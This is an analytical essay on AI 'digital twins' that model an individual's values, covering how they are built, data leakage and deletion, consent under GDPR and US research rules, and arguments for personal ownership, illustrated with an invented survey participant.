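# AI models of a person's values: privacy, consent and ownership

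## What a personal value model is and who has a stake in it

A personal value model is an AI system that predicts or expresses the values, attitudes and choices of one specific person. Its builders use material about the person, such as an interview, a long questionnaire or years of text messages, to steer a large language model, an AI system that writes text in reply to a prompt. The personal value model can then answer questions the person was never asked, such as how she would vote on a carbon tax or whether she would want doctors to keep her on a ventilator.

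Researchers and companies call such systems digital twins, AI twins or generative agents, and *Who Owns My AI Twin?* (Jurcys, Greenwald and colleagues, 2026) adds "AI doppelgängers" and "AI SIMs". In market research, *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a digital twin as a system that draws on one person's real responses and is designed to answer new questions as that person would. No set of answers captures a whole person, so every twin leaves something out. Jurcys and colleagues use a wider definition that includes a person's appearance and voice.

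A personal value model is best distinguished from a digital replica, which is a computer-made imitation of someone's face, voice or manner that others could take for the person. Some products are both, but a replica may involve no model of the person's values, as when a fraudster clones a voice to read out a script. A personal value model may be only a column of predicted survey answers, which nobody would mistake for a human being.

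### How it differs from a profile, an assistant and a persona

A streaming service's recommender profile is, in a sense, a model of the customer. It predicts which item she will click, watch or buy next, usually within one domain, and doesn't need to explain why. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias et al., 2026) distinguishes such profiles from systems that claim to represent what a person believes, prefers or would agree to, and whose output somebody acts on.

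An assistant with memory stores facts about its user in order to serve her better. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, call such agents "personalized" and reserve "personal" for agents that replicate the user. If she is a vegetarian, a personalized assistant will suggest a suitable restaurant, while a personal value model will answer as she would when asked whether eating meat is wrong. Both may store the same data, and an operator could go a long way towards turning the assistant into a value model by changing its instruction from "help this user" to "answer as this user". That is a good reason to follow Bonagiri and colleagues in judging a system by its use, regardless of whether the vendor calls it a twin.

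The demographic persona is the oldest of the three related methods in opinion research with language models, and the easiest to build. A researcher gives the model an age, a gender, a race and a political leaning and asks how a person of that kind would respond. The answer doesn't represent any particular person, and two people with the same traits get the same persona. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found that such prompts predicted individuals' survey answers about as well as predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone. A persona raises few privacy problems until somebody applies it to a real individual. If a clinic fills gaps in a patient's records with a persona's output for "patients like her" and treats that output as evidence about her, it is making a claim about her based on other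 people's data.

### Three ways to build one

Builders can put the source material in the prompt, have software search it for each question, or train the language model further on it. The choice affects how well the model works. It also determines where the personal data ends up, which affects how the data can be deleted and how it might leak.

The simplest method is to prompt a language model. Park and colleagues had an AI voice interviewer talk to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, producing transcripts of about 6,500 words each. To simulate a participant's answer to a question, their software pasted that person's transcript into the prompt with an instruction to imitate the speaker. The language model was the same for everyone and never changed. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) includes a commercial version of the prompt,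 which begins "You are the Digital Twin of a specific human" and then gives the participant's raw answers.

With this method, the personal data sits in a text file. The operator stores the file, and a copy goes to whoever runs the language model each time someone asks a question. Deletion is easy in principle, because the model of the person doesn't exist without the file, but copies may survive in logs and backups. Leakage is harder to prevent, because the language model reads the whole transcript every time it answers. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that a language model can correctly refuse to disclose private material in its prompt and still reveal information about it in the text it writes. An attacker who can query the same language model at will can train a decoder to detect that information.

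Some archives are too long to paste into a prompt. *Who are you?* describes a model that its lead author built of himself from 434,085 messages he sent and received between 2013 and 2024. His software split the conversations into passages of 500 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and stored them in an index arranged by meaning. At each turn of a new chat, it retrieved the 50 passages closest to what the participants were discussing. Those passages took up about 25,000 of the prompt's 31,000 tokens, and the rest held instructions, a personality profile, notes on his writing style and a short autobiography.

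This search step, which engineers call retrieval, leaves the data in at least two places, the archive and the index, and often in a third, since many systems also write summaries. Anyone who wants to erase one message has to delete it from all of them. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) notes that removing a fact from a commercial assistant's summaries may leave it in the chat history. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial assistants with memory, tested what such assistants still leaked after users had deleted everything. In one test condition, ChatGPT had a leakage rate of 26.7%, against 0.6% for Claude and none for Gemini. In the other, all five assistants leaked something, from 2.2% for Copilot to 18.1% for the companion app Replika. As a precaution, Wellyanto and colleagues destroyed both the processed messages and the index when their study ended, so nobody, themselves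 included, can run the system again.

The third method changes the language model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its output. *AI-native Memory 2.0* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2025) describes Second Me, a system from the company Mindverse that does this with one user's documents. The software extracts people, topics and facts from the records, writes practice questions and answers about them, and trains a small open model on the results. It also keeps the raw records and a set of written summaries as separate layers, so training supplements the other kinds of storage.

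Data in a model's weights has no identifiable location, so nobody can delete it as they would a sentence in a document. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) reviews research in which models memorised particular training examples, including links between named people and facts about them, and in which this information could still be recovered after a model had apparently stopped producing it. Deletion is hardest when many people's data has shaped one shared set of weights. Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach (2026), in *Separable Expert Architecture*, explain that removing one person's contribution then requires either retraining the model or using approximate methods that offer no guarantees.

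Their own design leaves the shared model unchanged and stores each user's influence in a separate bundle of 2 to 5 megabytes, which an operator can delete like any other file. With the bundle switched off, the output matched that of the unpersonalised model in 82 to 89% of checks, and they attributed the mismatches to random variation in the text. The design is promising, but they tested it on four made-up user profiles, so the evidence for it is thin.

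Park and colleagues got their most accurate predictions about a participant from a language model they had first trained on *other* participants' interviews and answers. A model of one person built this way may contain traces of hundreds of strangers' data, and if one of them asks for deletion, the request affects everyone's model.

### What people want them for

Survey researchers want to test questions and interventions on simulated respondents before using them with real ones. Companies want to test products and prices the same way. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) predicts individuals' answers in a pricing task, and the polling firm YouGov (2026) markets digital twins to businesses. Builders of personal agents, such as Wei and colleagues, want a model that fills in forms and deals with other people's software on its user's behalf. In medicine, a proposal that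 Jurcys and colleagues cite would use a "personalized patient preference predictor" to estimate which treatment a patient who cannot speak would have chosen. Some families may want, as a memorial, an archive of a dead relative's conversation that grandchildren can ask for advice.

### The parties

Nuala Brennan is an invented survey participant. She is 58, lives in Sligo in north-west Ireland, and dispatches ambulances. Through an online survey panel she belongs to, she joined a university study much like the one Park and colleagues ran. An AI interviewer asked for the story of her life, and she talked for two hours about the church she left in her thirties, her years as a union representative, the multiple sclerosis she has not mentioned to her employer, and the night the police arrested her brother Declan for drunk driving. Then she filled in a long questionnaire on politics, religion and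 family. Two weeks later she filled it in again so that the researchers could see how often her answers matched. She received 60 euros for taking part.

Nuala is the represented person, whom the model is meant to predict or speak for. The university team is the builder. It chose the questions, holds the transcript and wrote the software that turns the transcript into answers. Suppose a year later a market research company licenses the model to test advertisements for private health insurance. The company is then the operator, because it decides what to ask the model and who sees the replies. One party can fill several of these roles. A university that queries its own models is both builder and operator, and someone who runs Second Me on her own computer is both operator and represented person.

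Declan is in the model too, though he signed nothing and does not know that the study exists. He is there by design, because the interview protocol that Park and colleagues used asks people about arrests among their family and friends. Message archives also include many people in his position. *Who are you?* used an archive in which the author had written only 38.9% of the messages, and his 2,949 correspondents had not explicitly consented to the use of the messages. The same problem has since reached consumer products. Wellyanto and colleagues recount that in August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin through which ChatGPT can read, search and send a user's Apple Messages, and that critics objected mainly on behalf of the people who exchange messages with the user.

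These parties want different things. Nuala may want the model deleted, or a share of what it earns. *Majority of Survey Participants View AI Replacements with Skepticism* (2026), a survey by Prolific, a company that recruits participants for online research, reports that respondents wanted ownership, control and a share of the earnings from twins built on their data. The university wants to keep the model so that other scientists can check results that depend on it. The insurance advertiser wants frank answers about illness. Declan, if asked, would probably want his arrest taken out, but that night may best explain his sister's views on policing.

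### The legal words

Because Nuala lives in Ireland, the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) covers most of what happens to her interview. It defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Someone is identifiable if others can pick her out indirectly, for instance by details of her economic, cultural or social identity, so removing Nuala's name from the transcript does not by itself take it outside this definition. The EU is revising the GDPR, and White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the definition in their negotiating position. The GDPR also defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as predicting her preferences, interests or behaviour, which is nearly all that a personal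 value model does.

The model itself can also count as personal data. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, issued an opinion on AI models. According to the summary in Fox Rothschild's *How anonymous is your AI model* (2024), a model cannot count as anonymous if its makers designed it to provide personal data about the people whose data trained it. A model trained on Nuala's interview to answer as Nuala seems to fit that description.

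Special category data gets stricter treatment. Article 9, *Processing of special categories of personal data*, prohibits processing data that reveals, among other things, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health or sexual orientation, unless a listed exception applies. Nuala's two hours covered at least three of these categories. A model of anyone's values probably cannot avoid them, because political and religious views are much of what it is meant to predict.

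The controller is whoever determines the purposes and means of the processing, and it has most of the duties under the Regulation. In the study, the university is the controller. The market research company also becomes a controller once it decides for itself what to ask the model. A firm that only runs the language model on a controller's instructions is a processor. The Regulation does not cover purely personal or household activity, so it would not apply to Nuala if she built a model of herself at home from her own messages, even if Declan objected.

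Consent means a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of the person's wishes, by a statement or a clear affirmative act. It is one of several lawful bases for processing personal data. Varytimidou notes in *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models* that the Board also accepts a developer's "legitimate interest" as a possible basis. For special category data, the consent exception applies only if the consent is explicit and tied to specified purposes. Nuala ticked a box that said "research on social attitudes", and she and the insurance advertiser may read those words differently.

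### Four views on the terms

Supporters of informed consent with controlled access would let the university build the model if Nuala understood and accepted the range of uses, and would make outsiders apply before they could query it. Jurcys and colleagues argue that she should be its moral and legal owner because it derives from her data. Bonagiri and colleagues call ownership "the wrong frame" and would give her enforceable rights over the model, such as access, correction and deletion, whoever holds it. In September 2026, the British MP Chi Onwurah proposed a bill, *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, that would ban creating anyone's digital twin without that person's explicit consent, with exemptions for purposes such as educational research.

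## The case for informed consent and controlled access

Supporters of informed consent with controlled access want to govern personal value models the way researchers have long governed sensitive survey answers, such as how people voted, what they earned, how much they drank and whether they were happily married. Researchers have usually promised that an independent committee would review the study before it began, that they would explain what they wanted the answers for, that anyone could refuse, and that the sensitive files would go only to people who had signed for them. On this view, a model of Nuala is one more use of her answers, and the university should guard it as carefully as it guards her transcript.

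Informed consent with controlled access works even if nobody can make the data anonymous. Archives restrict files because some records can still identify a person after the names are removed, and Park and colleagues concede that interviews like theirs are difficult to anonymise. This approach also handles uses that nobody foresaw when the participant signed. A committee can reject a proposal in 2030 for a use that the drafters of a 2026 contract did not think to cover. Other scientists can still check the findings. *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), a policy brief by Park and colleagues from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), urges policymakers and researchers to work together on monitoring and consent, because the models hold sensitive data and can mimic a person.

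### What the rules require

In the United States, the basic rules are federal regulations called the Common Rule. Columbia University explains to its researchers that the core procedures are informed consent and approval by an Institutional Review Board (IRB), the American name for an ethics committee. Researchers must explain the purpose of the study, the foreseeable risks and how they will protect confidentiality, and they must let participants stop at any time. They may not ask participants to waive their legal rights, even in exchange for payment.

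Ordinary consent covers one described study. A revision known as the 2018 Requirements added broad consent, which lets researchers store identifiable information and use it in later studies that the consent form describes only in general terms. The form must state what types of research may follow, what information researchers may use, what kinds of institutions may receive it, and how long it may be kept and used. Unless the researchers plan to tell participants about each study, the form must also warn participants that they won't be told and that they might have refused some of the studies. If someone declines broad consent, an IRB cannot later waive consent for that person.

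The description also has to be detailed enough that a reasonable person would expect it to permit the research. The box Nuala ticked would probably fail that test. "Research on social attitudes" suggests a study of how views on policing vary by region, and few people would take it to mean a program that answers questions as if it were them. The Common Rule also defines research as work designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. Testing an advertisement for one insurer doesn't fit that definition, so broad consent to research wouldn't cover it.

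Under UK and EU data protection law, consent must be for specific purposes, which is awkward for an archive that cannot predict its future users. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened this requirement by letting people consent to an area of scientific research when the researchers cannot yet fully identify their purposes. The researchers must follow recognised ethical standards for that area and, as far as the research allows, let people agree to only part of it. Commercial work counts as scientific research if it can reasonably be described as scientific. If Nuala had lived across the border in Enniskillen, her consent would have had a fair chance of covering a university's later simulation study, but the insurance advertiser would have had to argue that its advertising test was scientific research.

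British health researchers already use consent this wide. TwinsUK (2025) holds data on around 11,000 twins, who fill in questionnaires, visit a clinic and post samples. Its ethics approval and consent now cover all future studies. Read literally, that would include a study that built a value model of each volunteer. Consent this broad leaves most decisions to the people who review data requests, and the volunteers have to trust them to reject uses that the volunteers would have refused.

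Commercial pollsters mostly fall outside the Common Rule, which binds research the federal government conducts or funds, and they rely on professional codes. The code of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) forbids members to sell or campaign under the guise of research. The code of the International Chamber of Commerce and ESOMAR, a global association of market researchers, requires researchers to tell people what they collect, why, and who may receive it and in what form. Both codes also require researchers to disclose their methods, so a pollster who passed off simulated answers as human ones would violate both. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, promise that Gallup will never do this and will not use simulated answers in its published population estimates.

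Such promises protect the people who read polls, but it is less clear what a pollster owes the person being simulated. The codes protect what respondents disclose, and it is open to interpretation whether a twin's answer to a question the respondent never saw counts as the respondent's information.

### What the Stanford participants agreed to

The study of 1,052 Americans applies the research tradition to value models more carefully than any other so far. Park and colleagues worked with Stanford's IRB on the consent procedure for more than six months. They paid participants $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys, $30 for the second round, and a bonus of up to $10 based on their choices in economic games. They told participants that the team would build models to simulate how they might behave or answer, and that other researchers might get access to the models and the data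 "strictly for academic purposes".

The team gave participants unusually frank warnings. The software would replace their names with pseudonyms, but their personal histories and political views might still get out as other researchers used the collection. Future models might also infer more from the interviews than was then possible. Participants may withdraw at any time, and the team will honour deletion requests for 25 years "to the best of our ability". It also promised to tell them about significant changes in the models' capabilities that might affect their privacy. The interviews date from the summer of 2024, when the team ran its simulations on OpenAI's GPT-4o. By 2026 it was giving the same transcripts to Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 5.5, the kind of change this promise covers.

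The 2024 version of the paper, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, included a plan for sharing the models. Academics who signed a usage agreement could get aggregated answers to fixed questions, such as those in the surveys the participants had taken. Anyone who wanted to ask individual models new questions would have to state the purpose of the research and its potential harms to the participants, and wait for approval. Stanford would run the models on its own server and send back only the answers, so the transcripts would stay on the server, except for a sample to show their format. It would also keep an audit log of all queries.

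The team modelled these restrictions partly on genome banks, and gave reasons for each. A researcher might identify a participant by asking the model probing questions, even without seeing the transcript. In the worst case, somebody might manipulate a model into producing defamatory statements and attribute them to the real person. The team also considered requiring every user to get approval from an ethics committee at their home institution, but noted that this would slow down machine-learning researchers, who don't normally need it.

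In the paper, the audit log was a tool for the university to monitor researchers. In January 2025, Park said the log lets participants see what their own agents are doing and gives them complete control over those agents, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025). A log that Nuala can read is a much better safeguard than one only the university reads, because she may object to uses that a committee finds harmless.

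Under the plan in the 2026 version of the paper, anyone can download the code and the aggregate results. Academics can apply for each participant's de-identified survey answers and for the simulation's answers to the same questions. Park and colleagues have released neither the interviews nor the simulations to the public, and their data statement describes no way for outsiders to ask a simulated person new questions. This change removes the riskiest part of the 2024 plan, but also much of the collection's value to other scientists, who had hoped to run their own experiments on it.

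### The company that followed

Three of the paper's authors, Joon Sung Park, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein, have since founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth, Robb Willer, holds equity in it. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) announced in February that Simile had raised $100 million. *The Human Layer of AI*, a page by Simile's investor Bain Capital Ventures, later gave a figure of more than $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion. Simile advertises a simulated society "populated by agents based on real humans", which companies use to rehearse earnings calls and predict the outcomes of lawsuits.

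Park and colleagues address the overlap. They designed the study, collected the data and did the first analyses before the company existed, though they revised the paper afterwards. Stanford holds all the data, and the participants' consent permits only academic research. The researchers state that nobody has used or will use the interviews or simulations commercially.

There is no sign that they have broken this promise, and the university's custody helps. But the boundary depends heavily on people who work on both sides of it. Banco Itaú, a Brazilian bank, helped to fund the study, and one of its executives now praises the product on Simile's website. An outside audit would be worth more to participants than the authors' assurance, and would also protect the authors.

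The consent terms could keep the transcripts out of Simile, but could not stop its founders from using what they had learned from the research. The company cites that research as proof that real people can be simulated accurately, and the participants who provided the data received about $100 each. Under research ethics, volunteers have never had a claim on what scientists learn from them, but someone who took part because the study was academic may still feel that she helped to launch a business.

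Simile needs other people's interviews for its commercial models. Marlar and Ritter report that around 1,000 members of Gallup's panel have given in-depth interviews since the autumn of 2025, and that Gallup and Simile turned these into agents. They also report that the two companies are now building more collections on other topics. Marlar and Ritter do not describe what the panel members agreed to. Simile's *Announcing our $100M Series A* describes the company's simulations as "grounded in consent". That may well be true, but without the wording of the consent, outsiders cannot tell whether a panel member who talked to Gallup about her life knew that companies might pay to question a model of her.

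### A public collection of twins

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) at Columbia University took the opposite course on access. In *Database Report*, they surveyed 2,058 Americans in four waves and published the results as Twin-2K-500, a dataset for building digital twins. They had a good scientific reason, since researchers who rely on closed data cannot check each other's claims. They gave the Stanford collection as an example of data that others could not get.

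The dataset contains a separate file for each person, which lists every question they saw, the options and their answers. Participants gave their age bracket, region, race, religion, party, income band and marital status. The questionnaire, printed in the preprint *Twin-2K-500* (2025), includes a standard anxiety scale and a standard depression scale, on which people chose between statements such as "I don't feel disappointed in myself" and "I hate myself". The team left out the depression scale's question about suicidal thoughts. The questionnaire also asked participants to describe, in at least three sentences each, the person they would like to be, the person they ought to be and the person they are. Participants spent just under two and a half hours on average and earned $37.

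Toubia and colleagues report that they told participants at the start about the four waves and the $10 bonus for finishing, and checked that people had understood. Their article doesn't give the consent wording. A follow-up study, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), records that Columbia's IRB approved the creation of the twins, so participants presumably saw a consent form. But readers of the original article can't tell whether the form mentioned AI models or the publication of individual records, the two facts a participant would most need to know.

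Others have already built on the release. *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) introduces a free service for running surveys on the Twin-2K-500 twins and a standard format for adding more collections. Its developers used it to rerun 19 experiments. Researchers can now, in effect, question someone who joined a survey in January 2025 without contacting her or asking a committee for access to her data. This seems harmless when the questions are about the price of shampoo, but because the service is open, no one can step in if they become more sensitive.

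### Whether consent to some questions covers all of them

A survey respondent can decide what to disclose with each question. If the interviewer had asked Nuala about abortion, she could have declined to answer. Her model will answer that question, and the operator can ask it a hundred times in different words. Gizmodo quotes an executive at CVS, a pharmacy chain that uses Simile to question simulated shoppers, on the appeal: "There's no fatigue." Fatigue in human respondents inconveniences researchers, but it also limits how much they can find out about each person.

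Defenders of the research tradition reply that statistics has always gone beyond the questions asked. Marlar and Ritter describe simulated answers as the next step in a long practice of predicting votes and purchases with models. Survey statisticians also routinely fill in a missing answer by predicting it from the respondent's other answers, without asking permission each time. The comparison is fair for totals, because a filled-in answer is usually averaged with others and nobody treats it as that respondent's opinion. But a value model can produce a sentence about abortion in Nuala's name, and her employer could read it.

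Consenting to answer questions therefore does not mean consenting to a model that can answer any question, but a person can consent to such a model separately. The Stanford participants knew that researchers would simulate them, for what purpose, and that the models might improve. They could not know every question in advance, but a committee that reviews new questions partly makes up for this. Without such review, as with a public dataset, participants have to accept the whole range of possible questions when they sign. Few people can judge that range well, partly because it grows with each new language model.

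Nuala's consent also doesn't protect Declan. Under the Common Rule, a person can count as a research subject if the investigator obtains identifiable private information about him, so an IRB might well ask what the interview will reveal about relatives. It could require the team to remove the relatives' names and the most damaging details before building the model. This is one of the better arguments for having a committee, since relatives have no part in negotiating a contract between Nuala and the university.

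### Turning old surveys into models

Polling firms and universities hold years of answers from people who have never heard of a digital twin. Builders of digital twins would like to use these answers because long histories are expensive to collect again, and American rules give them considerable room to do so. Researchers may generally study existing data without consent if they record it in a form that doesn't readily identify participants and make no attempt to identify them. For identifiable data, an IRB can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the research would be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare.

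Medical researchers have already used such a waiver to build twins. *TWICE* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) modelled intensive care patients from old hospital records to forecast how each patient's condition would develop and respond to treatment. The hospital group's IRB waived consent, and the team may not share those records. The team also used two other collections of patient records, which are controlled much as supporters of controlled access describe and are open only to credentialed researchers who sign a data use agreement.

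The case for a waiver is weaker for value models. Finding thousands of former intensive care patients, some of whom have died, is often impracticable, but a survey panel exists so that researchers can contact its members again. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* invited members of the Twin-2K-500 panel back for new studies within months. The case is also weaker because of what value models predict. A forecast of a patient's blood pressure gives her doctors information they need, but a forecast of her views on immigration may interest people she would never have told.

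Earlier promises also restrict what researchers may do. Columbia University advises its researchers that a new study outside the original consent may need fresh IRB approval, renewed consent or a waiver, even when participants agreed to let the university store and share their data. Sentis, a Canadian market research company, promises in its *Privacy Policy* that, unless it specifies otherwise, it will combine a respondent's answers with those of others and remove all personal identifiers. Building an individual twin would break the promise to combine answers even if the firm removed the respondent's name, because the twin requires her answers to be kept together and separate from everyone else's.

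A firm in this position could still train a model on everyone's answers to predict how a population would respond, which is close to what respondents expected. Before building models of individual respondents, it ought to ask their permission. If asking everyone is too expensive, the firm could ask a sample and see how many refuse. A high refusal rate would be good evidence that the original consent didn't cover individual models.

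### What withdrawal can undo

Suppose Nuala changes her mind. If the university has kept everything on its own server, it can delete her transcript, and nobody can then generate new answers from it. The published averages will stay the same, but this hardly matters to her. Deleting the transcript does not, however, remove her from any language model the team trained on it. The team has also put her transcript in prompts to every language model it has tried, so the university should know what each provider keeps and for how long.

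Once outside researchers have copies of the data, the university has less control over removing a participant's record. It can tell researchers who signed an agreement to delete her record, and it can deny further access to anyone who refuses. If the file is public, the curators can issue a new version without her, but people they don't know will still have the old one. Data protection law may give her a right to erasure, but she has to know who to send the request to.

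Anonymity also conflicts with the right to withdraw. If the curators destroy the list that connects names to records, they protect participants from a leak, but they can no longer find the record that someone wants removed. Stanford's promise to honour withdrawal requests for 25 years implies that it will keep some way of matching people to their records for that long, and anyone who stole it could put names to 1,052 life stories.

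The right to withdraw is therefore most useful when the data stays with the institution that holds it. This supports the query service that Park and colleagues proposed in 2024, which would have given researchers answers instead of files. It is also the strongest reason to prefer controlled access to a public release with better consent forms, because no one can recall a file that strangers have downloaded, however well the form is worded.

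### Tiered and renewable consent

Many of these problems come from asking for consent once, in general terms. Two changes would help. The first is tiered consent, which lets participants accept some uses and refuse others. Nuala's form could have had separate boxes for averages in academic studies, academic questions to her individual model, and commercial use, with a space to list subjects the model must not discuss. She might have accepted the academic uses, refused the commercial one and ruled out her health. Britain's 2025 Act already requires researchers to let people consent to only part of the research where its purposes allow.

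With renewable consent, the operator has to ask the person again after a fixed time or before a new kind of use. Conveo's *Research Participation Agreement*, a template from a company that runs AI interviews, covers a single research programme, and a participant who enrols in another has to sign again. This is a limited form of renewable consent, since it applies to new interviews and leaves open how long the company may keep using the old ones. For value models, it would make sense to ask again whenever the operator moves to a much more capable language model, because that changes what the old answers can reveal.

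Some people will not respond when asked to renew their consent. In Twin-2K-500, Toubia and colleagues had 2,509 complete responses in the first wave and 2,058 in the fourth, about a month later. They lost 18% of the participants even though they paid for every wave and added a bonus for finishing. Over five years, people move house and abandon email addresses, so the loss would be far greater, and those who replied might differ from those who didn't. An operator also needs a rule for people who don't reply. Deleting all their models would ruin the collection, and treating silence as agreement would make renewal pointless. A reasonable compromise is to keep their data for averages only and stop running their individual models.

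Tiered consent can also become a formality, because most people click through long forms. A participant who faces fifteen boxes may understand less than one who faces three. Researchers could test this by asking participants a week later what they had agreed to. Toubia and colleagues already used comprehension checks to make sure people understood the bonus, and a team could do the same for the consent form's sentence about AI models.

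There is still little evidence on what participants want. The main source is Prolific's survey, whose respondents asked for ownership, control and a share of the earnings. Both Prolific and its respondents have a financial interest in the issue, because Prolific sells access to human participants and the respondents earn money from surveys that twins might replace. Still, the builders need these people's cooperation, and Marlar and Ritter acknowledge that the technology could erode public trust. If people give guarded answers because they suspect that somebody will simulate them, ordinary surveys will suffer as well.

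Tiered consent and a readable audit log would give these respondents much of the control they ask for. They would not meet the demand for earnings, because researchers traditionally pay participants for their time and treat larger sums as a possible pressure to take part. Researchers also don't traditionally let participants own the result. Park seems to want more than his own study's terms provide. In the Stanford HAI article, he compares an agent to a person's genomic data and argues that the person it portrays should own and control it.

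## The case for ownership by the person represented

A consent form binds only the people who agree to it. If a former member of the university team passed Nuala's transcript to the insurance advertiser, the advertiser would not have promised her anything. If she owned the transcript, she could act against anyone who took or used it without her permission. This protection is the main attraction of Park's suggestion that people should own the agents that portray them.

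Jurcys and colleagues give the fullest defence of the idea, first in a preprint and then in an article published in *Computer Law & Security Review* in June 2026. The published abstract adds beliefs, preferences and values to the things a twin captures, so the argument plainly covers personal value models. The article is also slightly more cautious than the preprint, which called twins the "rightful property" of the people whose data they are based on. It says instead that owning the data "grounds a claim" to owning the twin.

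### From data to model

Borrowing an image from the Japanese anime *Ghost in the Shell*, Jurcys and colleagues call a person's data the ghost and the surrounding technology the shell, and argue that current law on digital identities protects the shell. For example, a player may spend years on a game character and still have only a licence to use it, because the platform owns it. Privacy statutes such as the GDPR let people ask for their data, but the company still holds it, and Jurcys and colleagues call the resulting control an illusion. They also see a market failure because, without a clear rule on who has which rights in personal data, the biggest companies keep it by default and smaller rivals have no reliable lawful way to get it.

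They then have to show that personal data can be property. They take three requirements from Roman law: the asset must have clear boundaries, the owner must have exclusive control of it, and it must be worth something to her. They concede that most American and European legal scholars reject ownership of data, but they reply that those scholars were discussing data in the abstract, at a time when companies' platforms held nearly all of it. Their own claim covers only the data a person has gathered into a "personal data enclave", meaning a cloud account or a device that nobody else can open.

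They argue that data inside an enclave meets all three requirements. The enclave marks the boundary, so a woman owns only what is in it at a given moment. Her password gives her exclusive control. If she combines her records from Google, Amazon, a fitness tracker and her doctor, nobody else has that combination. The data has value, they argue, because people worry about leaks and increasingly use their data for themselves. Jurcys, Donewald and colleagues had already argued in *Ownership of User-Held Data* that such data counts as an asset even though it is intangible.

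The last step of the argument extends ownership from the data to the model. An empty data vault has no value, and an operator can replace the software without changing whom the model represents. Nuala's data makes the model represent her, so Jurcys and colleagues conclude that whoever owns the data should own the model. They estimate that the old game avatar was roughly 90% shell and 10% ghost, and think a twin gets most of its value from the ghost.

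### What an owner could do

In *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract*, Fenwick and Jurcys (2025) propose that the owner of a digital twin be able to exclude others, authorise uses and benefit from the value of her data. She would also keep the final say over the twin's use, transfer and deletion. They would treat unauthorised duplication as a form of identity theft.

The power to exclude others from using the model would matter most to Nuala. If she relied on her consent form to object to the insurance advertiser, the two sides would argue about what "research on social attitudes" meant. If she owned the model, she would only have to show that it was hers and that she had not given permission.

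Licensing would let the person represented set terms. She could let academics question the model for free, charge companies, forbid questions about her health and end every licence after a year. Tiered and renewable consent would give her much the same choices, but the researchers would write the consent form. A company that wants a thousand models will probably offer everyone the same contract, so she may not write the licence either.

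Owning the model would also let Nuala move it. Jurcys and colleagues think nobody truly owns a twin that works on only one platform. If she used a commercial twin to handle her correspondence and the company doubled its price, she could take the twin to a competitor.

Ownership could also earn people money. Suppose a company pays €50,000 to test an advertisement on 1,000 models, and half of that goes to the people they represent. Each person gets €25, so three such studies would pay Nuala €75, more than the €60 she received for taking part. But she would have little bargaining power alone, because removing one model from a thousand barely changes the average result. She would do better through an association that negotiated for everyone. Owning the model would not settle who owns the text it produces, a question that Wolters Kluwer's *Who Owns Outputs Generated with AI Twins?* describes as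 neglected.

Ownership may also bring liability. Wellyanto and colleagues ask who is legally responsible if a twin publishes something defamatory. An owner who had licensed her model for a fee would be an obvious person to sue.

### Data the person does not hold

The property argument works poorly for survey participants. Nuala's transcript is on the university's server, and she has never had a copy. Because the transcript is outside any enclave of hers, the argument gives her no claim to it or to the model built from it. The argument best fits someone who runs Second Me on her own computer and already has the control that Nuala lacks.

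Nuala could use her rights under the GDPR to get a copy of the transcript and put it in an enclave. She would then own that copy and any model she built from it, while the university kept using its copy. The uniqueness of her combined records does not help her either, because Park and colleagues could simulate a participant from the interview alone.

American courts have also been reluctant to treat personal data as property. According to the New York Law Journal's *You Are the Product But Do You Own the Data* (2025), two federal rulings from 2012, in cases about LinkedIn and the iPhone, found no property interest in personal data. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has applied the law of conversion (roughly, the civil counterpart of theft) to an internet domain name, but in 2024 it declined to do the same for the copies of websites that appear on a user's screen. Its test requires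 that the interest be precisely definable and capable of exclusive possession, and that the claimant have a legitimate claim to exclusivity. Exclusive possession is harder to show for a transcript, which many people can hold at once, than for a domain name, which has one holder at a time.

Grimmelmann and Mulligan (2023) propose a theory of property that suits copies better. Under their theory, a person possesses data when she controls at least one copy of it, and anyone who interferes with that possession can be liable. This would help Nuala if a company locked her out of her own file. But the university would possess its copy in the same sense. Nuala wanted ownership so that she could stop the university from using that copy, and the theory seems to give her no way to do so.

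Jurcys also has a commercial interest in the question. He co-founded Prifina, a personal data technology company that would probably benefit from a rule rewarding people for keeping their data in personal vaults. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but the argument offers little to survey participants.

### Selling the model

People can sell what they own. As Solove argues in *Privacy as Property?*, companies would readily make people transfer their data and would gain even more power over it. Suppose Nuala's multiple sclerosis forces her to stop work, and a company offers her €5,000 for permanent rights to her model. She might well accept. She would then have less control than a research participant who signed an ordinary consent form, since the participant could still withdraw.

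Mundy (2026) thinks an actor will probably sign away their likeness in perpetuity eventually, and notes that perpetual licences have been lucrative for both sides in other contexts. A retiring star with a good lawyer may do well from such a deal, but Nuala would be negotiating alone. She would also be selling something that keeps producing new statements in her name. If she changed her mind about abortion at 65, the buyer could go on selling the answers she would have given at 58.

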